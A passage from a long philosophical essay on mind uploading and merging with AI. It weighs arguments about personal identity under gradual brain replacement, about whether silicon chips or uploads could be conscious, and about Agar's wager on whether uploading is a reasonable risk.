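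*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that Parfit's view, which may seem to offer the best hope for someone who wants to upload, takes away the usual reason for wanting it. People think they could become uploads because they take personal identity to be only a matter of certain patterns. But they want to become uploads because they care about their own future in a special way, and Parfit argued that this special concern makes sense only if identity is something more than patterns. A follower of Parfit could still want an upload to finish a book or look after the children, as one might want a trusted colleague to, but that is a weaker motive than the wish not to die, which companies such as Nectome appeal to.

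### Replacing one per cent a month

Chalmers thinks that replacing the brain slowly is much safer than replacing it all at once. He imagines someone called Dave, whose doctors replace one per cent of his brain each month with silicon circuits that work exactly as the old tissue did. After 100 months nothing biological is left in Dave's brain. The argument that he survives is short:

1. Each month, the person after the replacement is the same person as before it.
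2. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.
3. So the person after 100 months is Dave.

Since the second step follows from how identity works, a critic has to reject the first and say that a change of one per cent killed Dave in a particular month. Chalmers then makes the changes smaller, down to one neuron at a time, so the critic would have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill someone. We all lose neurons in ordinary life, and by that standard any of us might already have died without noticing.

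The critic could instead say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave fades away over the 100 months. Chalmers finds this odd too, because our bodies replace much of the brain's matter over the years, and nobody thinks this slowly kills us.

Chalmers's second argument depends on Dave's consciousness continuing throughout the process. If Dave stays awake, each replacement is too small to interrupt his experience, so he has one continuous stream of consciousness from the first month to the last. Chalmers considers this an extremely strong reason to say that Dave is still the same person.

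Then he speeds up the process. If Dave survives a replacement that takes 100 months, it is hard to see why he shouldn't survive one that takes several hours or minutes. The limit is replacing the whole brain in an instant, which is destructive uploading. Someone who accepts every step also accepts the procedure that Schneider considers fatal.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, and he would happily undergo it if the alternative were living on in an increasingly slow biological body. He leans towards thinking that destructive uploading also preserves the person, but he would hesitate before trying it because the arguments on each side are strong and can't both be right.

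### Does a slow change only hide the loss?

The first argument has the same form as a puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand from a heap still leaves a heap. If we repeat this often enough, it seems to follow that a single grain is a heap. Everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, even though no one can name the grain that made the difference. Similarly, being unable to name the month in which Dave died doesn't prove that he survived.

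Schneider reaches the opposite conclusion in *Future Minds* from almost the same example, in which doctors replace one per cent of the neurons at each visit. She starts with the end result, a brain made entirely of new material, and compares it to the astronaut's duplicate on the distant planet. If the duplicate is a mere replica, so is the person after the last visit. There must then have been some percentage at which the patient stopped existing, which is absurd, and Schneider concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

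Chalmers and Schneider agree that no particular percentage of replacement ends the person's existence. Chalmers starts from the first replacement, which he is sure is harmless, and Schneider starts from the last, which she is sure leaves a replica. Their dispute depends on whether the person at the end is really like the astronaut's duplicate, given that the person was changed slowly and in place, while the duplicate was made all at once and far away.

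Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who are optimistic about uploading, think that a person's survival doesn't depend on how fast neurons are replaced or how far the replacements are from the originals. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* sets out their argument in order to oppose it. Gradual replacement could take 1,000 days, one day or a second. If a person survived at one speed but died at another, there would have to be either an exact speed at which replacement became fatal or a range of speeds at which the person partly survived, and Wiley and Koene find both incredible. Even an artificial neuron in the skull sits a few thousandths of a millimetre from where the old one was, and they see no reason why a greater distance should matter. They conclude that we survive both gradual replacement and scanning, or neither.

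Weber replies that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary things. If a garage changes one part of your car at each service, you keep the same car, even after many years. If the mechanics throw every part away on the same day and assemble the same model from new parts, you have a new car. Weber argues that this is because a lasting object causes its own later states. Your car is red today because it was red yesterday. New parts can become part of this process, but only after a while, and only if enough of the old object is there to incorporate them.

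A simple model makes the idea clearer. An object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become an established part of the whole. If r parts change in each unit of time, then once the process is under way 3r parts are still new, and the share of established parts is

1 − 3r/100

When one part changes at a time, 97 per cent of the object is always established. The share falls to 85 per cent when five parts change at a time, and to 70 per cent when ten do. When 34 or more change at a time, at some point every part is new, and nothing is left of the old object to carry it forward. A destructive scan is like this, because the upload starts out entirely new. Weber concludes that it is reasonable to be optimistic about gradual replacement and pessimistic about scanning.

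Weber is right that we talk about cars this way, but the model relies heavily on parts becoming established, and it is hard to say what this means in a brain. By assumption, an artificial neuron does exactly what the old one did from the first millisecond, and after a week it still does nothing different. Weber also has to accept either a sharp cut-off or a range of cases in which it is indeterminate whether the person survived. Either is easy to accept for a car, but much harder for a patient who wants to know whether they will wake up.

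Slow replacement doesn't always preserve what we care about either. Suppose a forger replaces a Rembrandt one square centimetre at a time with a perfect imitation, over many years, while it hangs in a gallery. The gallery might still be entitled to call it the painting it bought, but visitors would feel cheated, because they came to see paint that Rembrandt had put there. Nobody would mind if a ferry were replaced bit by bit, as long as it still crossed the river. Whether gradual replacement hides a loss depends on whether a person is more like the painting or the ferry. If what matters about you is what your brain does, slow replacement loses nothing, but then it's unclear why fast replacement would. If the living tissue matters in itself, it is lost either way, and slow replacement just makes the loss harder to notice.

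The patient's report could not settle this. The new circuits work exactly as the old tissue did, so the patient would say all was well whichever view was true. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who have been through the process and seem unchanged, the belief that it kills will seem faintly ridiculous. He is probably right, but the impressions of friends could not settle the question either, because Schneider's replica would seem just as unchanged to them.

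### Losing a tenth each year

Dave's circuits leave his mind exactly as it was. Someone who wants to keep up with AI would not settle for that, because enhancement is meant to change the mind. Turner and Schneider imagine a package called "Merge" that would improve all of a customer's mental functions while moving them to the cloud over five years.

Suppose that, as a side effect of their upgrades, someone loses a tenth of their remaining original memories and traits each year, and new ones take their place. After n years the share that remains is

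0.9ⁿ

Suppose a person who merges gradually with AI loses 10 per cent of what remains of their original psychology each year. After one year, 90 per cent is left. After 7 years it is about 48 per cent, after 20 years about 12 per cent, and after 44 years less than 1 per cent. No single year's change looks alarming, since many people change that much after moving abroad or having a child.

Whether the person is still there after 20 years depends on how we resolve a problem that Thomas Reid raised in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he remembers the flogging and captures an enemy flag. Later, as a general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If being the same person means remembering what that person experienced, the officer is the boy and the general is the officer, yet the general isn't the boy. That is impossible for the same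 reason that there can't be two Jakes, which is that two things identical to a third must be identical to each other.

Parfit dealt with cases like this by separating two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering something you did or still having a belief or trait you had earlier, and it comes in degrees. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connections from one day to the next. Parfit counted the connections between two days as strong if there are at least half as many as hold from day to day in nearly everyone's actual life. The general doesn't remember the flogging, but he is continuous with the boy through the officer.

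Losing a tenth of the connections in a year means losing about 0.03 per cent in a day, so the chain of continuity never comes close to breaking. After 20 years, the person is fully continuous with the one who bought the first upgrade but has only about 12 per cent of the original connections. The buyer has survived if survival requires only continuity, but has lost most of the connectedness, which may be what the buyer cares about.

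If the same change happened in a single night, continuity would fail as well, because someone who woke up with 12 per cent of their memories and traits would have lost far more than Parfit's standard allows. But that person might be exactly like the person at the end of the 20 years. Going slowly therefore preserves continuity but doesn't improve connectedness. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that someone survives a complete overhaul of their mind if each stage is continuous enough with the last. That shouldn't satisfy a buyer who wants their love of their family and their sense of humour to last.

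The obvious reply is that this happens to everyone. A woman of forty remembers very little about being five and shares few of the child's opinions, yet nobody says the child is dead. Parfit accepted the comparison, and thought we might reasonably care less about our own distant future because our connections to it are weak. Growing up still differs from buying upgrades, because the woman changed largely through what she did and what happened to her, and she can usually explain why she no longer thinks as she once did. Some philosophers, whom Turner and Schneider discuss, hold that a person's identity partly consists in being able to tell such a story about their life. On that view, someone who chose each upgrade for a reason would be more likely to remain the same person than someone whose chip updated itself overnight. Software might write the story for its owner, but it is debatable whether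 a story the owner didn't write would be enough.

It also matters whether an upgrade replaces parts of a mind or adds to them. Someone who keeps all 1,000 original memories and gains 7,200 new ones also ends up with a mind that is only about 12 per cent original. But this person has lost none of the direct connections to the past, and on Parfit's account has nothing to regret. This is a good reason to prefer implants that only add, although it works better for memories than for character, because a hot-tempered person can't become patient and stay hot-tempered.

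In *Future Minds*, Schneider objects that patternists haven't said how much change is too much. Erasing someone's childhood would clearly destroy much of the pattern, while repairing worn-out cells would not. The unclear cases include deleting some bad chess habits, forgetting an unhappy relationship, adding a memory chip to do better at law school, and gaining a new sense such as echolocation. She expects that becoming superintelligent would involve changes like these.

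### What philosophers and brain preservers think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 54 per cent of the philosophers who answered the question said, or leaned toward saying, that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be death. Another 27.5 per cent chose survival, and the remaining 18 per cent gave another answer, such as being undecided.

The organisers had invited 7,685 philosophers, mainly from departments in English-speaking countries, along with people elsewhere who publish in English. About 23 per cent completed the survey. Most were men, and most had trained in the analytic tradition. The organisers put the question about uploading to a random sixth of the respondents and to anyone else who volunteered to answer more questions, and about 1,000 people answered it. So the result describes one part of academic philosophy, and perhaps mainly its keener members.

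The same survey asked about a teletransporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. 40 per cent chose death and 35 per cent survival, a much closer split than for uploading. The duplication argument applies equally to both cases, but the teletransporter's duplicate would have a living brain. Some of the philosophers who see uploading as death may therefore also doubt that a computer could be conscious, or think that we need biological brains.

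Their answers also depend heavily on their theories of identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, which covered a smaller group of departments, 67 per cent of those who favoured a psychological view thought people would survive the teletransporter, compared with 12 per cent of those who favoured a biological view. Whether a majority answers "death" therefore depends partly on which theories are popular. In 2020 about 44 per cent favoured a psychological view and 19 per cent a biological one, so many people whose theory seems to allow survival through uploading must still have rejected it.

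People who work on preserving brains are far more hopeful. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who preserve bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later, or who do research on it. Of the 22 who replied, 16 (73 per cent) at least leaned towards the view that an ideal whole brain emulation would be genuine revival. Five leaned against it or firmly rejected it, and one was unsure.

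We can infer little about anyone else from such a small group. McKenzie and colleagues found their respondents through their own contacts and among the speakers at a conference on the subject, and fewer than half of the 46 people they invited took part. They warn that practitioners are likely to be unusually optimistic, partly because some have a financial interest. One of the survey's co-authors works for Nectome, and another is Cerullo, who proposed branching identity. They asked people about emulation as an option for themselves, but anyone not interested in preservation could answer as they imagined a particular customer would, so some of the 22 answers may be guesses about other people.

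Still, almost a quarter of this group doubted that emulation would bring anyone back, although they had reason to hope it would. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic about having survived, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be upset. So if uploads existed and we surveyed them, we would mostly learn what the originals had believed.

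## Would the merged mind be conscious?

Susan Schneider has warned that joining brains to computers could be "suicide for the human mind", a phrase Futurism quotes from her article about Neuralink in the *Financial Times*. Part of her case concerns identity, because replacing too much of a brain might leave somebody else in its owner's place. Her argument about consciousness is separate, and it depends on an assumption that she does not claim to know is true:

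1. Certain parts of the brain produce a person's conscious experience.
2. Suppose that microchips cannot support conscious experience.
3. Someone merges with AI by replacing those parts of the brain with microchips.
4. Then that person's life as a conscious being shrinks or ends, even if the chips keep the body talking and acting as before.

Schneider told the journalist John Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that she was making the assumption about microchips "for the sake of argument". In an earlier interview with Nautilus, she said flatly that an upload would not be conscious, but also that it was too early to tell whether machines would be conscious.

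Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, report two reasons Schneider gives for taking the assumption seriously. The first is that carbon can form the molecules of life and silicon apparently can't, so the chemical difference might matter to consciousness too. The second is that the brain does much sophisticated work without any experience, as when a practised driver changes gear or the visual system turns a pattern of light into a scene with objects in it. The chemistry shows only that materials sometimes matter. I find the second reason stronger because it shows that sophisticated processing can happen without experience, even in the brain of a conscious person.

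Schneider points out that if the assumption is true, people could enhance themselves only so far before they began to lose consciousness. AI would have no such limit, so the most intelligent beings on Earth might not be conscious.

### Adding a chip and replacing a brain area

The argument doesn't apply to someone who adds an unconscious tool to an intact brain. Noland Arbaugh's implant presumably feels nothing, but he still has the neurons that produced his experiences before the operation. Schneider urges great care over adding even a single chip. That is sensible advice about surgery, but her argument supports it only if the chip replaces something that produces consciousness.

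The size of the replaced part is a poor guide to the risk of losing consciousness. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious, whereas damage to a small area of the brainstem can cause a coma. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides can't form lasting new memories, but they still see colours and feel pain. An artificial hippocampus might therefore leave its owner's experience intact even if the chip felt nothing.

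An implant meant to add to the brain could end up replacing part of it. If an implant that helps with vision worked better than the visual cortex and gradually took over its job, the cortex might fall out of use, as muscles do inside a plaster cast, even though no surgeon removed anything. A buyer should therefore also ask what the brain will stop doing.

### Chalmers's fading qualia argument

David Chalmers gave the best-known argument against Schneider's assumption long before she wrote about merging. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he argued that qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red, depend on a brain's functional organisation. A description of this organisation lists the brain's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which the present states and inputs determine the next states and outputs. It does not include what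 the parts are made of.

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow, the crowd is shouting, and he has a throbbing headache. He then imagines surgeons replacing his neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, each of which responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. At the end there is a complete silicon copy, which he calls Robot. His argument runs:

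1. Suppose that Robot has no experience at all.
2. Then, somewhere between Chalmers and Robot, experience either stops suddenly or fades.
3. If it stops suddenly, replacing one neuron turns off a whole field of vivid experience, and putting the neuron back turns it on again. No known law of nature has a jump like this.
4. If it fades, someone in the middle is conscious but has only faint experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe. Joe sees pale pink instead of bright red, hears a distant rumble, and feels the mildest twinge in his head.
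5. Joe has the same functional organisation as Chalmers, so he still admires the bright uniforms and complains about the noise and his headache.
6. So Joe is conscious, rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.
7. This is very hard to believe, and so is a sudden stop.
8. So Robot is probably conscious.

John Searle had imagined the same operation from the patient's point of view. The patient is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." He knows what he is experiencing but can't tell anyone. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they did when he was enjoying the game, and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did. Unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works, the patient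 can't have started to believe that he is going blind.

People can be wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome have lost their sight but sincerely insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works perfectly. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's ability to observe his own mind seems to be failing badly. Calling Joe healthy because his functional organisation is normal assumes that only organisation matters, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. I think Block is right, but anyone who rejects the argument on these grounds has to accept that a sensible person could be completely wrong about whether his own head hurts.

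### Could there be no fact about Joe?

In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) offers another reply. If admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replaced it with gold, one tiny piece at a time, there might be no fact halfway through about whether it was still a bronze. But it would never become a faint bronze, or a bronze of someone else. Similarly, suppose that a vivid experience of a basketball game simply is a certain pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity, and so whether there is any experience. At no point is Joe definitely having faint experiences, so he is never both definitely conscious and wrong about what he is experiencing.

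This answer runs into trouble if the surgeons replace all the neurons for vision first. It implies that Joe would then be blind but otherwise fully conscious, and unaware of his blindness, which is the kind of mistake Chalmers finds incredible. Mogensen avoids this with holism, the view that sights and sounds are conscious only as parts of one overall experience. On this view, the surgeons can't remove Joe's visual experience and leave the rest, because each part depends on a pattern that spans the whole brain.

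Holism is controversial, but Chalmers himself accepts a version of it. Some of its opponents think a small area at the back of the brain can produce a visual experience by itself, even when the person can't report it. If they are right, healthy people can have experiences they don't know about, and Joe's mistakes are less implausible.

It is much easier to believe there is no fact about whether a statue is a bronze than to believe there is no fact about whether a headache hurts. But Mogensen points out that consciousness evolved gradually, so anyone who rejects borderline cases of consciousness must believe that everything is conscious, that nothing is, or that there was a sharp line between the first conscious creature and its parents. That makes borderline cases easier to accept. Still, a patient would not find it reassuring to hear that after the third operation there will be no fact about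 whether she feels anything. Mogensen tries to show only that Chalmers's argument fails to establish that chips can be conscious, not that they can't be.

### The switch

Even if fading is impossible, a silicon copy might have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the original saw red. Chalmers's second argument, dancing qualia, is meant to rule this out.

Suppose that surgeons replace a brain with silicon in ten equal stages, and that its owner sees an apple as red before the first stage and blue after the last. Ten changes too small to notice can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. Suppose the surgeons now install that stage's silicon circuit in the original brain as a backup, next to the living tissue that does the same job, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch should noticeably change the colour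 the owner sees. But the brain's functional organisation is the same in both positions, so the owner would not notice any change.

Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case. He adds that if it could happen, it might already be happening to all of us, since the molecules in our brains constantly change without affecting what the brain does.

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let’s Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers’ Dancing Qualia Argument*, accuse Chalmers of using an expression in two senses. "Notice" is certainly a word to be careful with. It can mean having a different experience or forming the belief that one's experience has changed. Someone who thinks the material matters will say that the experience changes and the belief doesn't. That is strange, but not contradictory, as Chalmers admits. He originally considered dancing qualia the stronger of his two arguments,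 but according to Mogensen he now prefers fading qualia.

The switch also can't compare circuits that run at different speeds, because a very fast circuit would not work properly in an ordinary brain. Chalmers replies that one could slow the circuit down for the experiment. This leaves open whether speed itself affects experience. He thinks such an effect would be arbitrary, but the question matters to anyone who hopes to live as an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a brain.

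### Real chips and perfect copies

Both of Chalmers's arguments are about perfect functional copies, which real chips may never be. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao have raised the possibility that only something very like a living neuron could do everything a neuron does. Schneider expects chips to differ from neurons at a fine enough scale. Chalmers could still be right about perfect copies even if nobody could ever make one from silicon.

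Chalmers's arguments apply only while the brain's functional organisation stays the same, but people would buy enhancements to change how their brains work. A chip that made its owner brilliant at arithmetic would alter that organisation. A functionalist can answer that people's brains differ greatly and are all conscious, so a modest change is unlikely to end consciousness. I find that reasonable for an arithmetic chip but less convincing for a superintelligence, whose organisation might have little in common with that of any brain we know to be conscious.

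### Why integrated information theory rules out ordinary computers

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) implies that a perfect simulation of your brain on an ordinary computer would feel nothing. As Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch explain in *Consciousness* (2014), the theory starts from features they think every experience has, such as being unified and having definite limits, and derives what a physical system must be like to have them. Mainly, the system's parts must affect one another so much that the whole does more than the parts could separately. The theory's measure of this is Φ (phi).

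Two pairs of switches show roughly how it works. Each switch is on or off with equal probability, so the state of a pair contains two bits of information. In the first pair, each switch copies its own state from one moment to the next. The present state of the pair tells you both bits of its next state, but you could learn as much by looking at each switch separately:

2 − (1 + 1) = 0

In the second pair, each switch copies the other. The state of the pair again tells you both bits of the next state, but a switch considered alone tells you nothing about what it will do next:

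2 − (0 + 0) = 2

Only the second pair is integrated. The real calculation of Φ is far more complicated, but it too compares a whole with its parts.

Billions of neurons in a brain affect one another through loops, while each transistor in an ordinary computer directly affects only a few others. The computer's wiring is the same whether it is simulating a brain or adding up a bill. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that the computer would probably break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. By the same reasoning, a silicon brain whose parts physically affected one another as neurons do would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

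So the objection is to the computer's design, not to silicon. In gradual replacement, if IIT is true, chips placed where the neurons were and wired together in the same way might preserve consciousness, but sending the same processing by radio to a data centre would end it, even though the patient would behave identically in either case. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which criticises IIT, calls this a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism.

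Suppose surgeons replace Joe's neurons with parts of an ordinary computer that keep his behaviour exactly the same. IIT implies that his experience would shrink or disappear while he went on describing it as before. Supporters of the theory accept this because they think two systems can behave identically but differ in what they experience.

### Simulations and living things

Searle's simpler objection is that a computer simulating a brain needn't be conscious, just as a computer simulating a storm doesn't get wet and a simulated stomach doesn't digest lunch. In his best-known example, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols, and his answers convince people outside that he understands the language. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. He allowed that a machine might be conscious if it had the same causal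 powers as a brain, but he thought a program alone couldn't supply them.

He called his view biological naturalism. In his own version, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says more about what those powers might be. The brain's oldest function is to keep the body alive by predicting and controlling things such as heart rate and blood sugar, and Seth suspects that our most basic feelings come from this work. Software can move between computers because it is separate from the hardware, but a brain may have no such separation, since what a neuron does depends on how it feeds and repairs itself. Seth thinks consciousness in today's kind of computer is unlikely, but he does not claim it has been proven impossible.

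Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, go much further and hold that only a living thing can be a subject of experience. An organism begins to decay when its metabolism stops, whereas a data centre's hardware stays intact when the power is cut. In their view, a chip that replaced a neuron would do the neuron's job but wouldn't be alive, so experience would fade as more neurons were replaced. They expect that the patient's thoughts might come to feel mechanical or foreign along the way.

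They find some support in the experience of people with artificial limbs, one of whom compared wearing a prosthesis to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". I don't think this helps much. An artificial arm feels foreign partly because it sends back so little information, whereas Chalmers's chips send back everything the neurons did. The wearer can also report that the arm feels foreign, but Chalmers's patient reports nothing wrong.

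Seth's view is also hard to apply to partial replacement. An upload has no body to keep alive, so it lacks what Seth thinks matters, but a person with a silicon visual cortex still has a heart and a living brainstem that regulates it. If feeling starts in the brainstem, that person might remain conscious even if the silicon cortex contributed nothing.

### The functionalist reply

Chalmers answers the comparison with storms by pointing out that some simulations are the thing they simulate. A simulated rainstorm isn't wet, because wetness depends on what something is made of, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends on how something is organised. We can't know whether a simulated brain would be conscious until we know which of the two consciousness depends on, and the comparisons with storms and stomachs don't settle that.

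Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to say exactly what a simulation would have to copy. They start with a definition that considers only inputs and outputs. Let b(x, w) be the output of a system that starts in state x and receives the series of inputs w. Two states x and y count as the same if

b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every possible w

Matching a brain's outputs isn't enough, they explain, because a gigantic table that listed the right output for every series of inputs would then count as equivalent to a brain. They therefore also require that if disturbing one part of the brain would change another part in a certain way, disturbing the corresponding part of the simulation has the corresponding effect. The parts must also be real divisions in the machine, not just labels an observer has attached to it.

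Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, anything organised this way is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. Someone who denies that such a simulation is conscious must say what it lacks. Kanai and Ma don't claim that every brain simulation would qualify, or that any present computer does.

This is a good answer to the bare claim that a simulation isn't the real thing. It is less effective against the more specific objections that a simulation lacks physical integration (IIT) or life (Seth). It is also debatable whether an upload on ordinary hardware would meet Kanai and Ma's own conditions. Changing the number that stands for one neuron would affect the numbers for its neighbours, as it should. But the neurons would be entries in computer memory, and a critic could say that they count as neurons only because the programmer labelled them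 that way.

The views lead to these verdicts:

| View | Brain-like chips that replace neurons in place | Upload on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious, if the chips copy the organisation closely enough | Conscious, on the same condition |
| IIT | Conscious, if the chips physically affect one another as neurons do | Not conscious |
| Searle | Conscious only if the chips have the brain's causal powers | Not conscious just because it runs the right program |
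| Seth | Doubtful, because the chips are not alive | Unlikely |
| Bekkers and Ciaunica | Consciousness fades | Not conscious |

None of these views gives a reason to think that adding an unconscious device to a healthy brain would end the person's experience. They differ most over whether an uploaded mind would be conscious.

### Schneider's chip test

Schneider hopes we can find out whether chips can support consciousness without first agreeing on a theory of it. In her chip test, doctors temporarily suppress a small area of someone's brain and have a chip take over its work, while the person watches closely for changes in their experience. If part of the experience disappears, the person says so and the doctors stop. Otherwise, they go on to the next area. If someone reached the end with no loss, that would show that chips of this kind can. One failure wouldn't prove the opposite, since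 the chip might be badly made, but a long series of failures by good engineers would be evidence that silicon can't support consciousness.

Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the test won't convince the people who need it, despite the apparent appeal of relying on the only person who could know. Suppose one area of the brain normally produces the feeling of thirst and another checks how the person feels. Doctors replace the first area with a chip that sends out the same signals. Because the checking area receives the same input as before, the person would sincerely say, "Yes, I'm still feeling thirsty," whether or not they still felt any thirst.

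Anyone who already believes that chips can support consciousness doesn't need the test. Someone who doubts it would not believe a fully artificial brain that said it was conscious, and Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to believe a half-artificial one either. Replacing the brain slowly doesn't help, because it may be easier to make a mistake gradually than all at once.

Doctors could try switching the living tissue back on and asking the person what the interval had been like. But their memories of it would depend on the chip's signals, so they would remember being thirsty whether or not they had felt thirst.

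Chalmers, who expects chips to preserve consciousness, agrees that he would report no change after receiving a perfect one. He predicts that the experience would make him even more convinced that he was right, though he admits it would not be proof. A patient's report could change only if the chip sent different signals from the tissue it replaced. If a patient then said that the left half of the room had gone dark, doctors couldn't tell whether the cause was the different signals or a failure of silicon to support consciousness.

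The test would still be worth doing. A patient who lost half of her sight would want to know before the next operation, and functionalists could use the test to check whether a chip had copied everything important. But it can't show whether a good copy feels anything.

Theories of consciousness face a similar problem. Engineers can often replace a network that contains loops with a larger one that has none and gives the same answers. Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that the first may be conscious and the second can't be, but both would give the same reports, so no report could show that IIT is right. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends this problem to functionalist theories by considering a system whose program is replaced with the shortest one that produces the same outputs. If a theory predicts that the experience changes, it conflicts with the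 reports, which stay the same. If a theory always predicts the same experience for the same outputs, it only restates the reports. If this argument is correct, functionalists are no better able than their opponents to find out whether a merged mind is conscious by asking it.

### What the experts' 90 per cent means

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 how likely it was that digital minds are possible in principle. They defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, which includes brain simulations as well as AI. Among the 66 who answered, the median was 90 per cent and the most common answer was 100 per cent. The median estimate of the probability that anyone would ever create one was 73 per cent.

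The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad found them mostly through research groups on digital minds, AI organisations and their own professional contacts, and they warn that the sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. A philosopher who considers the idea absurd is less likely to work in the field or answer a long survey about it. Some participants gave the gradual replacement argument as a reason for their answer, so their confidence isn't independent evidence that the argument works.

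A person considering an upload should not read the figure as a 90 per cent chance of waking up conscious. For digital minds to be possible in principle, only one kind of computer system, perhaps one that nobody has imagined yet, has to be capable of experience. The customer needs a particular upload, on particular hardware, to be conscious. For any one person's estimates, the chance of that is

P(digital minds are possible) × P(this design could be conscious, if they are) × P(the copy is good enough, if the design could be)

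Suppose that someone accepts the 90 per cent, gives the design a 70 per cent chance, and gives the company a 50 per cent chance of making a good enough copy. The result is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315

or a little under a third. The last two numbers are invented, and an optimist could choose higher ones. The participants thought brain simulations were the type of system most likely to be capable of experience, which is a reason to give a faithful upload better odds than a chatbot. But even with a perfect copy on the best possible hardware, someone who accepts the 90 per cent can't consistently give the upload a better chance than that of being conscious.

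## Is it reasonable to merge without knowing whether you would survive?

A company may well offer uploading before philosophers agree on what consciousness is or what makes someone the same person. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks its customers could still decide sensibly. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued that they should refuse if there is a real chance that uploading would kill them, even if they believe it would probably work.

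### Agar's wager

Agar called this argument "Searle's Wager", because John Searle denied that running a program is enough for a mind. He modelled it on Blaise Pascal's argument that believing in God is a good bet. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, sets out four possible outcomes:

| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is you | Searle is right: the upload has no conscious thought |
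|---|---|---|
| You refuse | You live, but miss the largest enhancements | You live, and escape death |
| You upload, and the process destroys your brain | You live much longer, with a far better mind | You are dead, and a machine has taken your place |

Refusing to merge is safe whether or not a person would survive merging. The wager also covers gradual replacement, once electronics do more of a person's thinking than neurons do. Agar does not object to replacing outlying parts of the brain, such as those that process vision.

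The argument also depends on what people would give up by uploading. Agar expects them to have a lot to lose, because he thinks medicine will probably extend life enormously before anyone can upload a mind. He borrows the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's idea of "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than those years pass. Medicine could reach that point without fully understanding the brain, whereas uploading requires that understanding and a way to turn it into software.

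Agar also thinks people would gain less than Kurzweil supposes. A one-in-ten chance of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million are both worth $100,000 on average, but most of us would take the first, because a million dollars already buys most of what we want. In the same way, someone who is healthy, long-lived and good at languages may not badly want a mind the size of a galaxy. Such a mind might not even want what the person wants now. Agar suspects that most parents would be as horrified by the thought of no longer caring about their children as by being unable to protect them.

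### Levy's reply

Agar wrote that if reasonable people can disagree, the probability that Searle is right is not zero, and that "This is all that the Wager requires". Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, answers that nobody could live by this rule, because too many actions might lead to death, including crossing the road. John Danaher, in a summary of Levy's argument written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that even the implants Agar accepts carry this risk, since replacing a single part of the brain might end consciousness. Pascal could ignore how small a probability was only because he promised an infinite reward. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to kill than Agar believes.

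Agar conceded in his reply, *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012), that the size of the risk matters. According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar also appeals to epistemic modesty. If people who know as much as you do, and have no ulterior motive, disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. His earlier example was someone who is 80 per cent sure that computers can think. That leaves a 20 per cent chance of death if they upload, which is higher than the one-in-six chance in a turn of Russian roulette.

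Agar uses an imagined bet to show how little we trust our own philosophy. An all-knowing being offers you a small sum if your main philosophical beliefs are true, but you die if they are false. Agar is confident that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. Danaher objects that this only restates the wager. The bet also has a tiny prize, even though Levy's other complaint is that Agar underestimates the prize in the wager.

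People who already had centuries of health ahead of them might prefer the gamble of uploading to ordinary enhancements, just as a multimillionaire might prefer a small chance of £150 million to a certain £1 million that would change nothing. Agar replies that we can't judge uploading from the standpoint of minds far greater than our own, and that becoming such a mind might erode our individuality. But the people who face the choice will be long-lived. Levy is right that Agar can't count their long lives as part of what they would lose and then use our present tastes to judge what they would gain.

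### The odds for three people

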